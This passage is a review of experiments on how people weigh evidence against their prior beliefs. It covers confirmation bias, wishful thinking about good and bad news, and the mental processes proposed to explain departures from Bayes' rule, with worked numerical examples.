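Jern and colleagues' explanation of the death penalty results described in the previous section depends on distrust of researchers, but they also offered one that doesn't. Perhaps students thought about how strongly the penalty deters crime, not simply whether it does. A supporter who thinks a very strong effect is likely and a weak one very unlikely has good reason to treat a finding of a very weak effect as a fluke, which makes the study finding a very strong effect more persuasive. In their example, one study at each extreme should raise a supporter's belief from 80% to 85% and lower an opponent's from 20% to 15%.

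They tested this reasoning in a medical task, which let them control people's prior beliefs. They told 417 people online that a patient had one of four diseases, which were grouped into two classes of two. A chart showed how many earlier patients had each disease. Participants judged which class the patient's disease was more likely to belong to, saw two contradictory test results, and judged again.

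Which way they should have moved depended on which diseases the tests indicated. The table uses probabilities from an example in the paper, in which each test is right 70% of the time. The diseases in the more likely class have probabilities of 40% and 25%, and those in the other class have 30% and 5%.

| Test results | Belief in the likelier class before | Correct belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% disease and 5% disease | 65% | 82% |
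| 25% disease and 30% disease | 65% | 50% |
| One test for each class, no disease named | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, the result naming the rare disease is probably wrong, so the other result deserves more belief. The prior is a legitimate reason to doubt one result, and the other result then strengthens the prior. Jern and colleagues therefore dispute the claim that this kind of reasoning is always a mistake. They accept that it is a mistake when a person dismisses the less likely result completely instead of allowing some chance that it is right.

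Participants' answers shifted in the predicted directions, but many people did not follow Bayes' rule. Before the final judgement, Jern and colleagues reminded some participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be right. Among these people, 43% became more confident when they should have, compared with 22% when their confidence should have stayed the same. When they should have become less confident, 63% did. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident, even when people should have become more confident.

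Where the evidence cancelled out, confidence should not have changed, but 39% of those who got the reminder became less certain and 22% became more certain. Participants had no stake in the invented diseases and took their priors from a chart, so we can infer little from the result about how people treat evidence against opinions they care about. It does show that some people can discount contrary evidence for a good reason and stop when that reason is absent.

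### Scientists and journal reviewers

Koehler found that advanced graduate students in the sciences, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, rated studies more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the gap between ratings of agreeable and disagreeable studies was larger for those with stronger beliefs, as Bayes' rule predicts. In both groups, the gap was also larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This fits the rule too, because readers can check a specific feature directly and have less need to infer it from the result.

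In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) notes, as Koehler does, that not every bias in interpreting research breaks a normative rule. But even when people should rate evidence that agrees with their beliefs more highly, the difference in their ratings can be too large.

In the experiment described in *Publication Prejudices*, 75 journal reviewers judged manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. Because they all read the same description of the procedure, they had less legitimate reason to judge the manuscripts differently. A surprising result may still suggest that the researchers made a mistake they didn't report, but it can't make the described procedure any worse. An experimenter could separate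 doubts about the procedure from doubts about its execution by asking reviewers to rate the planned procedure and then to estimate how likely the researchers were to have carried it out properly.

### Political arguments

Arguments are in some ways a better test than studies, because readers can see the whole argument. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann measured people's beliefs about eight claims, including one about whether abortion should be legal in the United States, and had them rate arguments about those claims. In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, Hedrih (2025) reports the results of three experiments.

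People rated good arguments, which gave relevant statistics or causes, higher than bad ones, which restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. But agreement with the conclusion affected ratings about three times as much as argument quality did. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, where half the participants rated the arguments before giving their own opinions, so asking for opinions first did not cause it.

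The factor of three depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments and how strongly participants felt about the topics, so it doesn't measure error. Some of the effect may also be legitimate. One good argument included the figure that America's rate of gun homicide is 25 times the average of comparable countries. Someone who doubts this figure because it conflicts with what she knows should find the argument weaker. This reason doesn't apply to an argument that only restates its conclusion, because it offers no evidence to doubt.

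The third experiment came closer to isolating an error. Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote arguments in which some of the evidence supported the conclusion and the rest opposed it. They then rearranged essentially the same sentences to end with the opposite conclusion. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. The quality of the evidence can't explain why the two groups preferred opposite versions, since it was nearly the same in both. But left-leaning readers may have found the left-leaning evidence more believable, in which case the whole passage did support their side better. To rule this out, the experimenters would have had to ask participants how much they believed each sentence.

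### Mixed findings on neutral questions

People seem to favour agreeable evidence much less when they have no strong opinion. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2025), in *Time for an Update*, gave 297 people 20 psychological hypotheses that no one appeared to have studied, for example that hungry people are more cooperative than full ones. Participants judged how likely each hypothesis was, saw the results of 4 to 12 invented studies as green ticks and red crosses, and judged again.

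People gave evidence far from their prior about as much weight as evidence close to it. A further, unplanned analysis by Schreiner and colleagues suggested that people gave the most weight to evidence at a moderate distance and less to evidence very close or very far away. People who said they knew more about a topic gave the studies much less weight, although their claims to expertise were probably unfounded. People who trusted psychological science more gave the studies more weight.

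The number of studies changed participants' answers only slightly. For someone who starts at 50% and learns that two-thirds of the studies found the effect, seeing 12 studies instead of 6 would raise the estimated answer by only about one percentage point. If the studies were independent and each was right 70% of the time, the answer should rise from 84% to 97%. Participants may have trusted the studies less than that, or suspected that they shared the same flaws.

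Schreiner and colleagues say that their design doesn't allow a comparison with a Bayesian model, because nobody knows whether the hypotheses are true. We could still check whether each person's answers are consistent with each other, but only if we knew how reliable that person thought the studies were. But they asked about trust in psychological science in general, and only at the end.

### Experts who agree with one another

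Madsen and colleagues did ask participants about trust beforehand. These participants lost trust in an economist who predicted a crash, then regained it when two others agreed. The same 100 people also considered a forecast they found likely, that Norway's salmon population would grow over five years. On average, they put the probability of this at 81% and biologists' reliability at 73%. Three biologists then said, one after another, that they were certain it would happen.

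If we put those averages into Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust in the first biologist should rise to 81% after her own report and to 84% after all three. Participants' ratings rose only slightly, both in this experiment and in a second one with another 100 people. So participants did not trust agreeable experts too much, and may have trusted them too little. The comparison is rough, because Madsen and colleagues asked for a general rating of reliability, whereas the model uses the probability that a source is always right. The model also assumes that an unreliable expert is equally likely to give either answer.

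Participants also responded sensibly to doubts about whether the experts were independent. In the second experiment, Madsen and colleagues told some people that all three experts had studied at the same school, without saying whether it was a good one. These people's trust in the experts and belief in the forecast both fell, but neither fell among people who learned that the experts had studied at different schools.

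### A benchmark for each person

To separate error from correct inference, experimenters need to ask people how reliable they think a source is before showing them what it reports. Each participant would read a study's method but not its result, then estimate how likely the hypothesis is to be true and how likely the study is to be sound. She would also estimate how often sound and unsound studies find each result when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The experimenter would then show her a randomly chosen result, ask again about the hypothesis and the study, and compare her new answers with those she would reach by applying Bayes' rule to both beliefs together, using her earlier estimates.

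The questions about unsound studies matter more than they may seem to. The table compares two supporters of the death penalty who are both 80% sure it is a deterrent. Both give a study a 60% chance of being sound and think sound studies are right 90% of the time. One thinks unsound studies find deterrence half the time, whatever the truth. The other thinks most researchers oppose the death penalty, so unsound studies find deterrence only 20% of the time.

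| Correct answer | Unsound studies find deterrence 50% of the time | Unsound studies find deterrence 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agreeing study is sound | 69% | 85% |
| Chance that a contrary study is sound | 44% | 33% |
| Belief in deterrence after an agreeing study | 92% | 95% |
| Belief in deterrence after a contrary study | 58% | 64% |
| Belief in deterrence after one of each | 80% | 89% |

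If both women rated an agreeing study at 85% and a contrary one at 33%, only the first woman would be making a mistake. If both moved to 89% after mixed evidence, the first would be polarising irrationally but the second would be following Bayes' rule. An experimenter who knew only their opinions on the death penalty could not tell which woman was being irrational.

The advance questions might prompt people to reason more carefully than usual, so a comparison group should rate the evidence without answering them. People may also find it hard to say how often unsound studies go wrong, and random errors in their answers would produce departures from the benchmark even if they didn't favour agreeable results. Averaging over many people who saw randomly chosen results would reduce the effect of these errors, provided they are no more common for agreeable results than for contrary ones. Thaler's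 news experiment, described in the next section, avoids most of these problems by using messages that should leave a Bayesian's trust in the source unchanged.

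## Does wanting a belief to be true change how evidence is weighed?

Many supporters of the death penalty presumably hope that it deters murder, and most students hope that they are clever. If they give too much weight to evidence that agrees with them, it may be because they already believe the conclusion or because they want it to be true. Benjamin calls the second tendency preference-biased inference. In his version of Grether's equation, a person has this bias if the weight c is larger for good news than for bad news. As with supporting evidence, she can favour good news and still infer too little from it.

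### News that is welcome but contrary

To separate this bias from prior-biased inference, an experimenter needs people who hope for something they don't expect. Suppose the engineer is still 80% sure of a leak but hopes the pump is sound, because she must pay for any repair from her own budget. The inspector is right 70% of the time. The table shows her answers if she gives a weight of 1.2 to reports that the pump is sound and 0.8 to reports of a leak.

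| Report | Bayes' rule | Favours supporting reports | Favours welcome reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaking" (supporting, unwelcome) | 90% | 92% | 89% |
| "Sound" (contrary, welcome) | 63% | 67% | 59% |

If she repaired pumps for a living and hoped for a leak, the last two columns would be identical. Likewise, if a student both expects and wants a high score, her answers can't show which bias she has.

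Experimenters can control what each person hopes for by paying them if a particular state turns out to be true, as Charness and Dave did. They can also choose to pay for the less likely state. A comparison task in which people have nothing at stake also helps, because people may treat "yes" and "no" differently for reasons unrelated to hope.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues' participants learned more from reported wins than from reported losses, which could reflect a preference for good news or for evidence that they had chosen well. Benjamin describes similar learning tasks in which Palminteri and colleagues (2017) also showed people what the option they had rejected would have paid. People learned more about that option from results that were worse than expected. Palminteri and colleagues concluded that people favour whatever confirms their choice, although someone who has just rejected an option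 may also be glad to see it do badly.

### Feedback on intelligence and looks

Möbius and colleagues gave people an IQ test and asked how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each person then received four signals, each right 75% of the time, and gave a new estimate after each one. According to Benjamin, people gave good news an estimated weight of 0.27 and bad news 0.17, where Bayes' rule would give 1. They gave their priors almost exactly the correct weight (0.98). The difference between the weights on good and bad news is small compared with how far both fall below 1.

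Möbius and colleagues argue that both errors could serve a purpose. In their model, people enjoy thinking well of themselves but make worse decisions if they are too optimistic. The best compromise is to give bad news less weight than good news, and to limit the resulting risk by giving all news too little weight.

For comparison, participants repeated the task for a robot whose initial chance of being a high scorer matched their own first estimate, to the nearest 5 points. According to the published abstract of *Managing Self-Confidence*, both biases were substantially less pronounced in this task. The difference between good and bad news disappeared in the researchers' preferred sample, which excluded anyone who had ever revised in the wrong direction or had never revised in the right one. In the full sample, however, people also gave more weight to signals that the robot had scored well,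 though they had no obvious reason to care about its score. Some of the difference may therefore come from how people treat "yes" and "no".

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied beliefs about intelligence and beauty. People's answers were fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news they were much less predictable and took little account of how strong the news was. People who received bad news were also reluctant to learn more. In a neutral comparison task, the direction of the news made no difference. However, Benjamin notes that Eil and Rao found stronger inference from good news only for beauty, and found no difference for intelligence, where Möbius and colleagues did find one.

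### Dice with $80 at stake

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used a wider set of comparisons. He asked 326 students in New York about four events. Two depended on dice, one on whether the student had guessed a past day's temperature correctly, and one on whether the student had scored in the top 15% on a quiz. Some students judged another student's quiz result instead of their own. For each event, students drew a token that determined whether they would receive an extra $80 if the event had happened.

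The students then received three signals, each right two-thirds of the time. Coutts explained this by telling them that each signal came from one of three gremlins, picked at random. Two of the gremlins always told the truth and one always lied. The table compares his estimates with those of Möbius and colleagues. For events in which students had no stake, "good news" means a signal that the event had happened.

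| Experiment | Weight on good news | Weight on bad news | Answer from 50% after good news (correct answer) | Answer from 50% after bad news (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius and colleagues, own IQ score | 0.27 | 0.17 | 57% (75%) | 45% (25%) |
| Coutts, money or self-image at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 | 60% (67%) | 37% (33%) |
| Coutts, nothing at stake | 0.58 | 0.81 | 60% (67%) | 36% (33%) |

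Coutts's students gave bad news more weight than good news, but they did almost exactly the same when they had nothing to gain. Students judging their own quiz result gave bad news a weight 0.24 higher than good news. The gaps were even larger for the two dice events, at 0.35 and 0.48, although dice have no bearing on self-image. Students judging someone else's quiz result showed a gap of only 0.02, so if Coutts had compared only the two versions of the quiz, the difference would have looked like unusual modesty or an unusual sensitivity to bad news about oneself.

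Coutts suggests that people give more weight to whichever signal they have seen more often. By the last round, students who had received one "yes" and two "no" signals gave "yes" a weight of 0.31 and "no" a weight of 0.97. For those who had received two "yes" signals and one "no", the weights were 0.86 for "yes" and 0.56 for "no". The events in his experiment were unlikely, so 63% of all signals were "no", which would give bad news more weight on average. This could also help explain why students in Seda Ertac's (2011) experiment, who received feedback on a mathematics quiz, drew stronger inferences from bad news, since good news was less common there too. It doesn't explain the opposite result in Möbius and colleagues' experiment, where good and bad signals were about equally common.

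### Eleven experiments that disagree

Benjamin counted the results of experiments in economics. Three papers, including Charness and Dave's, found that people drew stronger inferences from good news than from bad. Three found the opposite, though in one of them this happened only when people stood to lose money. Five found no difference. Benjamin calls the evidence confusing, and none of the obvious explanations accounts for the disagreement. Prior-biased inference could be mistaken for a stronger response to good news, but Möbius and colleagues and Eil and Rao found the stronger response without finding prior-biased inference. Papers that allowed for people's priors still disagreed. Differences in the signals don't explain much either, because Coutts got a different result from Möbius and colleagues with a very similar design, in which the signals were only somewhat less reliable.

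Studies may disagree partly because researchers treat mistakes differently. In the experiment by Buser and colleagues, students were about twice as likely to revise their estimate in the wrong direction after bad news as after good news, which suggests self-protection. But they were also about 6 percentage points more likely to leave their estimate unchanged after good news, which suggests the opposite. Discarding revisions in the wrong direction, as Coutts did, removes some of the evidence for a bias towards good news and keeps the evidence against it. However, a wrong revision may be only a careless slip, and including it can lead researchers to mistake carelessness for the effect of wanting a belief to be true.

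Buser and colleagues also compared each student's answers on three tests, which measured pattern recognition, verbal ability and calculation. Students started out more confident about the skills that mattered more to their field of study, and they revised those beliefs less after feedback. But they didn't favour good news more for these skills than for the others. Caring about the answer seems to have made these students respond less to both good and bad news.

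Experiments with money give similarly mixed results. Barron, in *Belief updating*, gave people a financial stake in which of two urns the computer was using and found no significant difference in how they responded to good and bad news. Kozakiewicz reports a strong difference, using a control condition designed to isolate deliberate distortion of beliefs. More recent experiments suggest that the setting matters. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, describes two of them. In Drobner (2022), people favoured good news if they didn't expect to learn the truth soon, and otherwise treated good and bad news alike. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, and more of it when the evidence was ambiguous.

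### Is this message true?

In all these experiments, people knew how reliable the signals were. Michael Thaler (2024) instead tested whether people trust a source more when they like what it reports. This is difficult to test because Bayes' rule can also justify more trust in a source that agrees with one's prior, as the previous sections showed. Thaler therefore designed messages for which Bayes' rule doesn't justify this extra trust.

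As Qiao describes the experiment, participants first guessed the answer to a numerical question about a political topic or their own performance. Each person's guess was their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants judged which source had sent it.

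Suppose a Republican gives her median guess for the murder rate under a Democratic president, and a source then tells her the true rate is higher. A truthful source would say this if the rate is above her guess, and a lying source would say it if the rate is below. She considers each 50% likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should trust the source exactly as much as before. This holds however extreme her guess is, because it already reflects her opinions about crime and the president.

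Participants placed too much trust in messages that favoured their own party or their own performance. An error in trust produces an equal error in belief. For example, a Republican might read a message saying that a rate is above her median guess. The message is true only if the rate is above her guess, so if she gives the message a 60% chance of being true instead of 50%, she must also think it 60% likely that the rate is above her guess. A Democrat with the same median guess who gives the message only a 40% chance of being true must think this 40% likely, so the same message moves their beliefs in opposite directions.

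The design depends on people giving their real medians. If the Republican states a more moderate figure than she believes, she may think it 55% likely that the rate is above that figure. She should then consider "higher" 55% likely to be true and "lower" 45% likely, and the 10-point gap would not be an error. Although random slips of this kind cancel out across people, guesses that regularly lean against one's own side don't, so an experimenter would want to check that people consider their guesses equally likely to be too high or too low.

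Qiao also describes other experiments on uncertain sources, with less clear-cut results. Bolte and Fan (2024) found that people judged flattering reports more likely to be independent pieces of information than identical unflattering ones, yet their final beliefs about their test scores showed no significant bias. As in the death penalty studies, a biased judgement about the evidence did not necessarily lead to a biased belief. Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) found the strongest bias towards good news when people knew how accurate the feedback was and none when its accuracy was ambiguous, although one might expect ambiguity to leave more room for wishful thinking.

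### Two accounts of the same ball

Qiao studied how people interpret a signal when they know two possible accounts of how it arises. The 193 participants, students at Purdue University, saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y. The computer chose a cart by a coin toss, chose X or Y with a stated probability, and drew a ball from that urn. Participants saw only the ball's colour and judged the chance that it came from an urn X. In one problem, X and Y were equally likely and the urns held these proportions of purple balls.

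| | Purple in urn X | Purple in urn Y | Chance of drawing purple | Chance of X after purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 60% | 29% |
| Both carts, by Bayes' rule | | | 53.75% | 49% |

After a purple ball, a Bayesian averages the chances of X implied by the two carts, giving slightly more weight to cart B because it makes a purple ball more likely. Some people instead use only the cart that best fits the ball, which gives a 29% chance of X. After an orange ball, cart A fits better, and it also implies a 29% chance. Someone who uses this rule therefore lowers her estimate from 50% whichever colour she sees, whereas a Bayesian can't expect to change her mind in a known direction, as explained in the first section.

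Participants did 27 rounds in which X and Y paid the same and 27 in which X paid more, in random order. The extra payment was only about 13 cents a round, and participants could also win about 53 cents for an accurate estimate. Qiao used the equal-payment rounds to sort people by the rule that best fitted their answers.

| Best-fitting rule | People | Rise in the estimate for X when X paid more |
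|---|---|---|
| Averages both carts | 132 | 0.5 points |
| Uses the cart that fits best | 33 | 8.4 points |
| Stays at the prior | 28 | not reported separately here |

The overall rise was 1.7 points. The rise among people who averaged was too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the effect came from the sixth of participants who relied on one account. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how erratic their answers were, the group relying on one account grew to 63 people and its rise shrank to 4.9 points, which was still significantly larger than the rise among those who averaged.

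Qiao proposes that a person who uses one account at a time can switch to the other, which produces a large jump. In the problem above, changing carts after a purple ball moves her answer from 29% to 74%. Seven people had answers very close to the best-fitting rule in this problem. When X paid more, six of them jumped to answers close to those of the other cart, and none moved to the average.

The switching explanation has gaps. In Qiao's model, a preference strong enough to cause a switch in this problem must multiply the odds on X by at least 1.7. For someone who averages, the same preference would raise the estimate by about 13 points, far more than the half-point Qiao observed. So either the people who rely on one account are also more swayed by money, or they are so unsure which cart fits better that a slight preference can settle it. The model also implies larger effects in problems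 where the two carts fit almost equally well. The estimates were in that direction but weren't statistically significant.

### Estimating the risks of life

Psychologists have found much more consistent evidence of a bias towards good news, but their method's benchmark is disputed. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as having a car stolen or developing Parkinson's disease. They then showed each person how common each misfortune was in the population and asked again. They counted a figure below the person's first estimate as good news and a figure above it as bad news. Benjamin reports that in almost all experiments of this kind, people change their estimates by more percentage points after good news.

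Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that flaws in the method produce this result. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the result remains when researchers correct those flaws. The dispute is hard to settle because a population average has no known reliability as evidence about one person. How far she should change her belief about herself depends on what she previously thought the average was and on how she differs from other people.

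For example, a woman might put her own risk of an illness at 10% because she believes the average is 20% and that her healthy habits make her safer than most. She learns that the average is 15%. By Sharot's rule this is bad news, because 15% is above her own 10%. But the illness is rarer than she thought, and if her odds relative to the average stay the same, her risk should fall to about 7%. Had she learned that the average was 5%, which counts as good news, it should have fallen to about 2%. A researcher would record a large change after good news and a change in the wrong direction after bad news, though she made no mistake. People who think they are at higher risk than average can seem biased in the opposite direction, so the overall distortion depends on which group is larger.

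The comparison also depends on whether changes in belief are measured in percentage points or log-odds. If one person estimates their risk of a bad event at 30% and another at 10%, and both adopt the average risk of 20%, each moves 10 points, but the second person moves about one and a half times as far in log-odds. Equal changes in percentage points would then mean a stronger response to bad news in log-odds.

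Another objection is that people who receive good news differ from those who receive bad news, since whether the news is good or bad depends on their own first estimate. Kuzmanovic and colleagues (2015) addressed this by making up the averages, which they set a random amount above or below each person's estimate. People still changed their estimates more after good news, so differences between the two groups can't be the whole explanation. But random figures alone don't show how much people should change their estimates. The woman with healthy habits could receive 15% or 5% by chance, and she should lower her estimate in both cases. To identify an error, researchers also need to ask what she thought the average was and how closely she thinks her own risk follows it.

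## What mental processes could produce these departures?

Wishful thinking can't explain most errors in urn tasks, because people have no reason to care which urn the computer picked. Psychologists and economists have therefore looked for causes in how people calculate, direct their attention and gather evidence. Several of these causes could produce the same answer to a single problem. They are easier to tell apart when someone who already holds a belief sees evidence for and against it from both reliable and unreliable sources.

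### Imprecise calculation

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, divide belief revision into two stages. A person first forms a simplified picture of the problem, then does an imprecise calculation with it. The imprecision makes her answers vary too little with the evidence.

A simple way to represent this is to pull every answer part of the way towards 50%. Suppose the engineer's answers move a quarter of the way from the correct probability to 50%. If she starts at 50% and a 70% reliable inspector says "leaking", she goes to 65% instead of 70%. If she starts at 80%, the same report leaves her at 80% instead of raising her to 90%. A report of "sound" takes her to 60%, slightly below the correct 63%. If the inspector is only 60% reliable, "leaking" lowers her from 80% to 77%, when it should raise her to 86%.

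Imprecision can make people react too little to supporting evidence and too much to contrary evidence. Ba and colleagues found both patterns in urn tasks with unequal priors. Participants also revised their beliefs in the wrong direction nearly three times as often after supporting signals as after contrary ones.

Base-rate neglect produces a similar pattern, and it could have a similar cause if people remember their earlier beliefs imprecisely, as Ashinoff and colleagues propose. Strong contrary evidence separates the two explanations. If a 90% reliable inspector says "sound", the engineer's belief should fall from 80% to 31%. A pull towards 50% would leave it too high, at 36%, while base-rate neglect with a d of 0.6 would take it too low, to 20%.

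### Attention to the most obvious possibility

The simplified picture matters more when there are many possibilities. In an example from Ba and colleagues, an investor sees the price of an asset rise. Before the rise, the asset was equally likely to be any of five types, whose chances of a price rise are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the best type, with the 70% chance, increases from 20% to 28%. But the best type is the one that a price rise most readily brings to mind, so she may give it too much attention.

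In the model, this is equivalent to counting the signal 1 + θ times, where θ measures how strongly attention distorts her view. If θ is 1, she counts the price rise twice and gives the best type a 36% chance. Imprecise calculation then moves this figure back towards an even split, so whether she overreacts depends on which distortion is larger.

Ba and colleagues tested this by varying the number of bags from 2 to 11. People generally underreacted with two equally likely bags, but most overreacted with three, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags increased. Limiting people's attention also increased overreaction. When the researchers changed the task to direct attention to an arbitrary bag, people overrated that bag and, on average, underreacted.

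For problems with two hypotheses, though, the attention stage adds almost nothing. Imprecise calculation alone accounted for essentially all the predictable departures from Bayes' rule in the simple tasks, but only 36% of them in the complex tasks, where adding the attention stage raised the figure to 92%. Most experiments on supporting evidence use two hypotheses, so they can't show whether attention to the most obvious possibility contributes to the departures.

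### Neglecting one feature of the evidence, or two

People can also misjudge how strong the evidence is before they do any calculation. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) models people as starting from the strength they are used to and adjusting only partially, depending on how much attention they pay to each feature of the evidence. Suppose the engineer usually deals with inspectors who are right 70% of the time, and adjusts only halfway for a different one. She treats a 90% reliable inspector as 80% reliable, and a 55% reliable one as 62.5% reliable. She gives the good inspector's report 0.63 of its proper weight and the poor inspector's report about 2.5 times its proper weight. Augenblick and colleagues attribute the same pattern to imprecise perception of strength.

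The strength of evidence often depends on more than one feature, and neglecting two of them can remove the underreaction to strong evidence. Suppose the engineer has no prior opinion, and several independent inspectors, each right 55% of the time, all say "leaking". She is used to hearing three reports and again adjusts only halfway from three to the actual number, so she treats one report as two and nine as six.

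| Reports of "leaking" | Correct answer | Neglects their number | Neglects their number and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | 60% | 74% |
| Nine | 86% | 77% | 96% |

If she partly neglects only the number of reports, she overreacts to one report and underreacts to nine. If she also overrates each inspector, every additional report moves her too far. This outweighs her insensitivity to the number of reports, so she overreacts to both one report and nine. This happens only because the inspectors are worse than the ones she is used to. Bastianello and Imas report experiments that support their model and its proposed mechanism.

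Neither kind of neglect depends on what the engineer already believes. If she misjudges a report's strength, she makes the same error in log-odds whether the report supports or contradicts her prior belief, so these accounts can't explain prior-biased inference.

The same is true of distrust. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that many departures from Bayes' rule are equivalent to following the rule while being unsure how the signal arises. They also show that people with complete trust differ from those without it in caring only about the likelihood ratio. To them, a signal that appears 70% of the time under one hypothesis and 30% under the other is as good as one that appears 7% and 3% of the time. Suppose instead that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the signal is random and appears half the time whatever the truth. For her, the likelihood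 ratio is 1.9 for the common signal but only 1.3 for the rare one. An experimenter could use such pairs of signals to test the theory, discussed earlier, that people in urn tasks underinfer because they doubt the experimenter.

A problem's setting may also affect whether people attend more to the prior or to the evidence. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) analysed 48 people's answers to urn problems and to versions of the cab problem with the same structure. Participants relied more on the prior in the urn problems and more on the evidence in the cab problems. Stating the figures as frequencies instead of probabilities did not reduce either bias.

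### Selective weighting after a choice

None of the accounts so far explains why people would give extra weight to supporting evidence, but making a choice might cause them to. *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which ten people watched a cloud of moving dots and said whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They then watched a second cloud, whose direction was independent of the first, and estimated the average direction of the two. The correct answer gives both clouds equal weight. People gave the second cloud more weight than the first if it moved to the side they had chosen, and less if it moved to the other side.

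This design can also distinguish extra weight on supporting evidence from a constant push towards the favoured answer, which look the same when all the evidence is equally strong. Talluri and colleagues varied the second cloud's direction and measured how well people's estimates separated neighbouring directions, such as 10 and 20 degrees. The estimates separated directions better on the chosen side. There were also signs of a constant push, but it could not explain this difference because it would shift both estimates equally.

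The weighting followed people's choices more closely than the first cloud's actual direction. Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern in older data from 21 people. Each person saw eight numbers, judged whether their average was above 50, then saw eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen. An earlier analysis of those data had shown that making a choice reduces sensitivity to all later evidence, and the selective effect is in addition to this general loss.

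In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025), 30 people saw twelve discs in sequence and estimated the centre of the region they came from. After six discs, people either judged whether the centre was to the left or right of a line, or received a cue to the side that was right 75% of the time. Later discs on the chosen or cued side had more influence on the final estimate. The effect was stronger after people's own choices than after cues, although the cues were right more often than the choices on the trials that the researchers compared (67% against 59%). The effect lasted for only the next two discs, so we can't assume that it lasts for weeks or years outside the laboratory.

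Park and colleagues also recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The recordings contained about as much information about the positions of contrary discs as about supporting ones, but people's estimates reflected less of the information about contrary discs. The evidence that the brain registers both equally well is good for trials with cues and weaker for trials with choices. If the brain does register both equally well, people have the contrary evidence available but underuse it, so incentives or training might help.

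Kappes (2020) found that people took account of how strongly others held an opinion when it agreed with their own judgement, but not when it disagreed. A highly reliable source that disagreed with them would then have little more effect than an unreliable one.

### What confidence does to later evidence

*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether confident people are more selective about new evidence. In three studies of 28, 23 and 25 people, participants judged whether dots were moving left or right, rated their confidence, then saw more dots and judged again.

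To change confidence without changing accuracy, the researchers increased the proportion of dots moving in the wrong direction from 5% to 15%, and added enough dots moving in the right direction to keep the task equally hard. In the first study, this raised confidence by 2.4 percentage points, a small effect (0.21 standard deviations), and hardly changed accuracy. The more a person's confidence rose, the more their changes of mind tended to fall (correlation −0.69). The other two studies replicated this correlation.

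Even under Bayes' rule, confident people should change their minds less often, because they have a stronger prior. To separate this effect from a bias in weighing evidence, Rollwage and colleagues used a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for "left" or "right". In this model, a strong prior moves the starting point closer to one threshold, while a bias makes supporting evidence build up faster than contrary evidence. In the second study, the pattern of choices and response times implied that confidence had both effects. The 95% intervals were 0.08 to 0.18 for the effect on the starting point and 0.11 to 0.26 for the effect on the rate of build-up, measured on different scales. In the third study, brain recordings showed that after confident choices, people processed supporting evidence more strongly and contrary evidence hardly at all.

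The design complicates this result because the second set of dots always moved in the true direction, so people saw contrary evidence only after a mistake. A lapse of attention could cause both the mistake and the poor use of the later evidence, although it is less clear why people would be highly confident in a choice made during a lapse. The experiments by Talluri, Park and their colleagues don't have this problem, because contrary evidence could also follow a correct choice.

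Choices and confidence ratings can also reflect the prior to different degrees. In the first of three experiments from 2023, 21 people made two judgements about moving dots on each trial. They knew that the second set of dots would move right if their first answer was correct and left if it was wrong, so someone who was 80% sure of her first answer should have begun the second judgement 80% sure that the dots would move right. The researchers compared trials in which the first display was clearer with trials in which the second was clearer, keeping the total information equal. Accuracy on the second judgement was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when the second display was clearer, so people were giving the prior too little weight. They underweighted it less in their confidence ratings than in their choices. Experimenters who record only choices may therefore find more base-rate neglect than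 those who ask for confidence.

### Can a biased weighting improve decisions?

Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, simulated decision-makers who see one piece of evidence, choose between two options, see another piece and choose again. An unbiased decision-maker adds the two pieces in log-odds. A biased one first multiplies the second piece by 1 + b if it supports the first choice and by 1 − b if it doesn't. When b was large, the proportion of correct final choices fell from 85% to about 77%. The loss was greatest when weak evidence came first and strong evidence second, because the bias then gave too little weight to strong evidence against a choice based on weak evidence.

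They also simulated a bias that grows with confidence, as it did in their experiments. The bias is b × 2 × (confidence − 50%), so it disappears when a person is completely unsure. With b at its maximum of 1, an engineer who is 80% confident gives supporting evidence a weight of 1.6 and contrary evidence a weight of 0.4. At 55% confidence, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9. This bias did very little harm, because people who are unsure stay open to correction.

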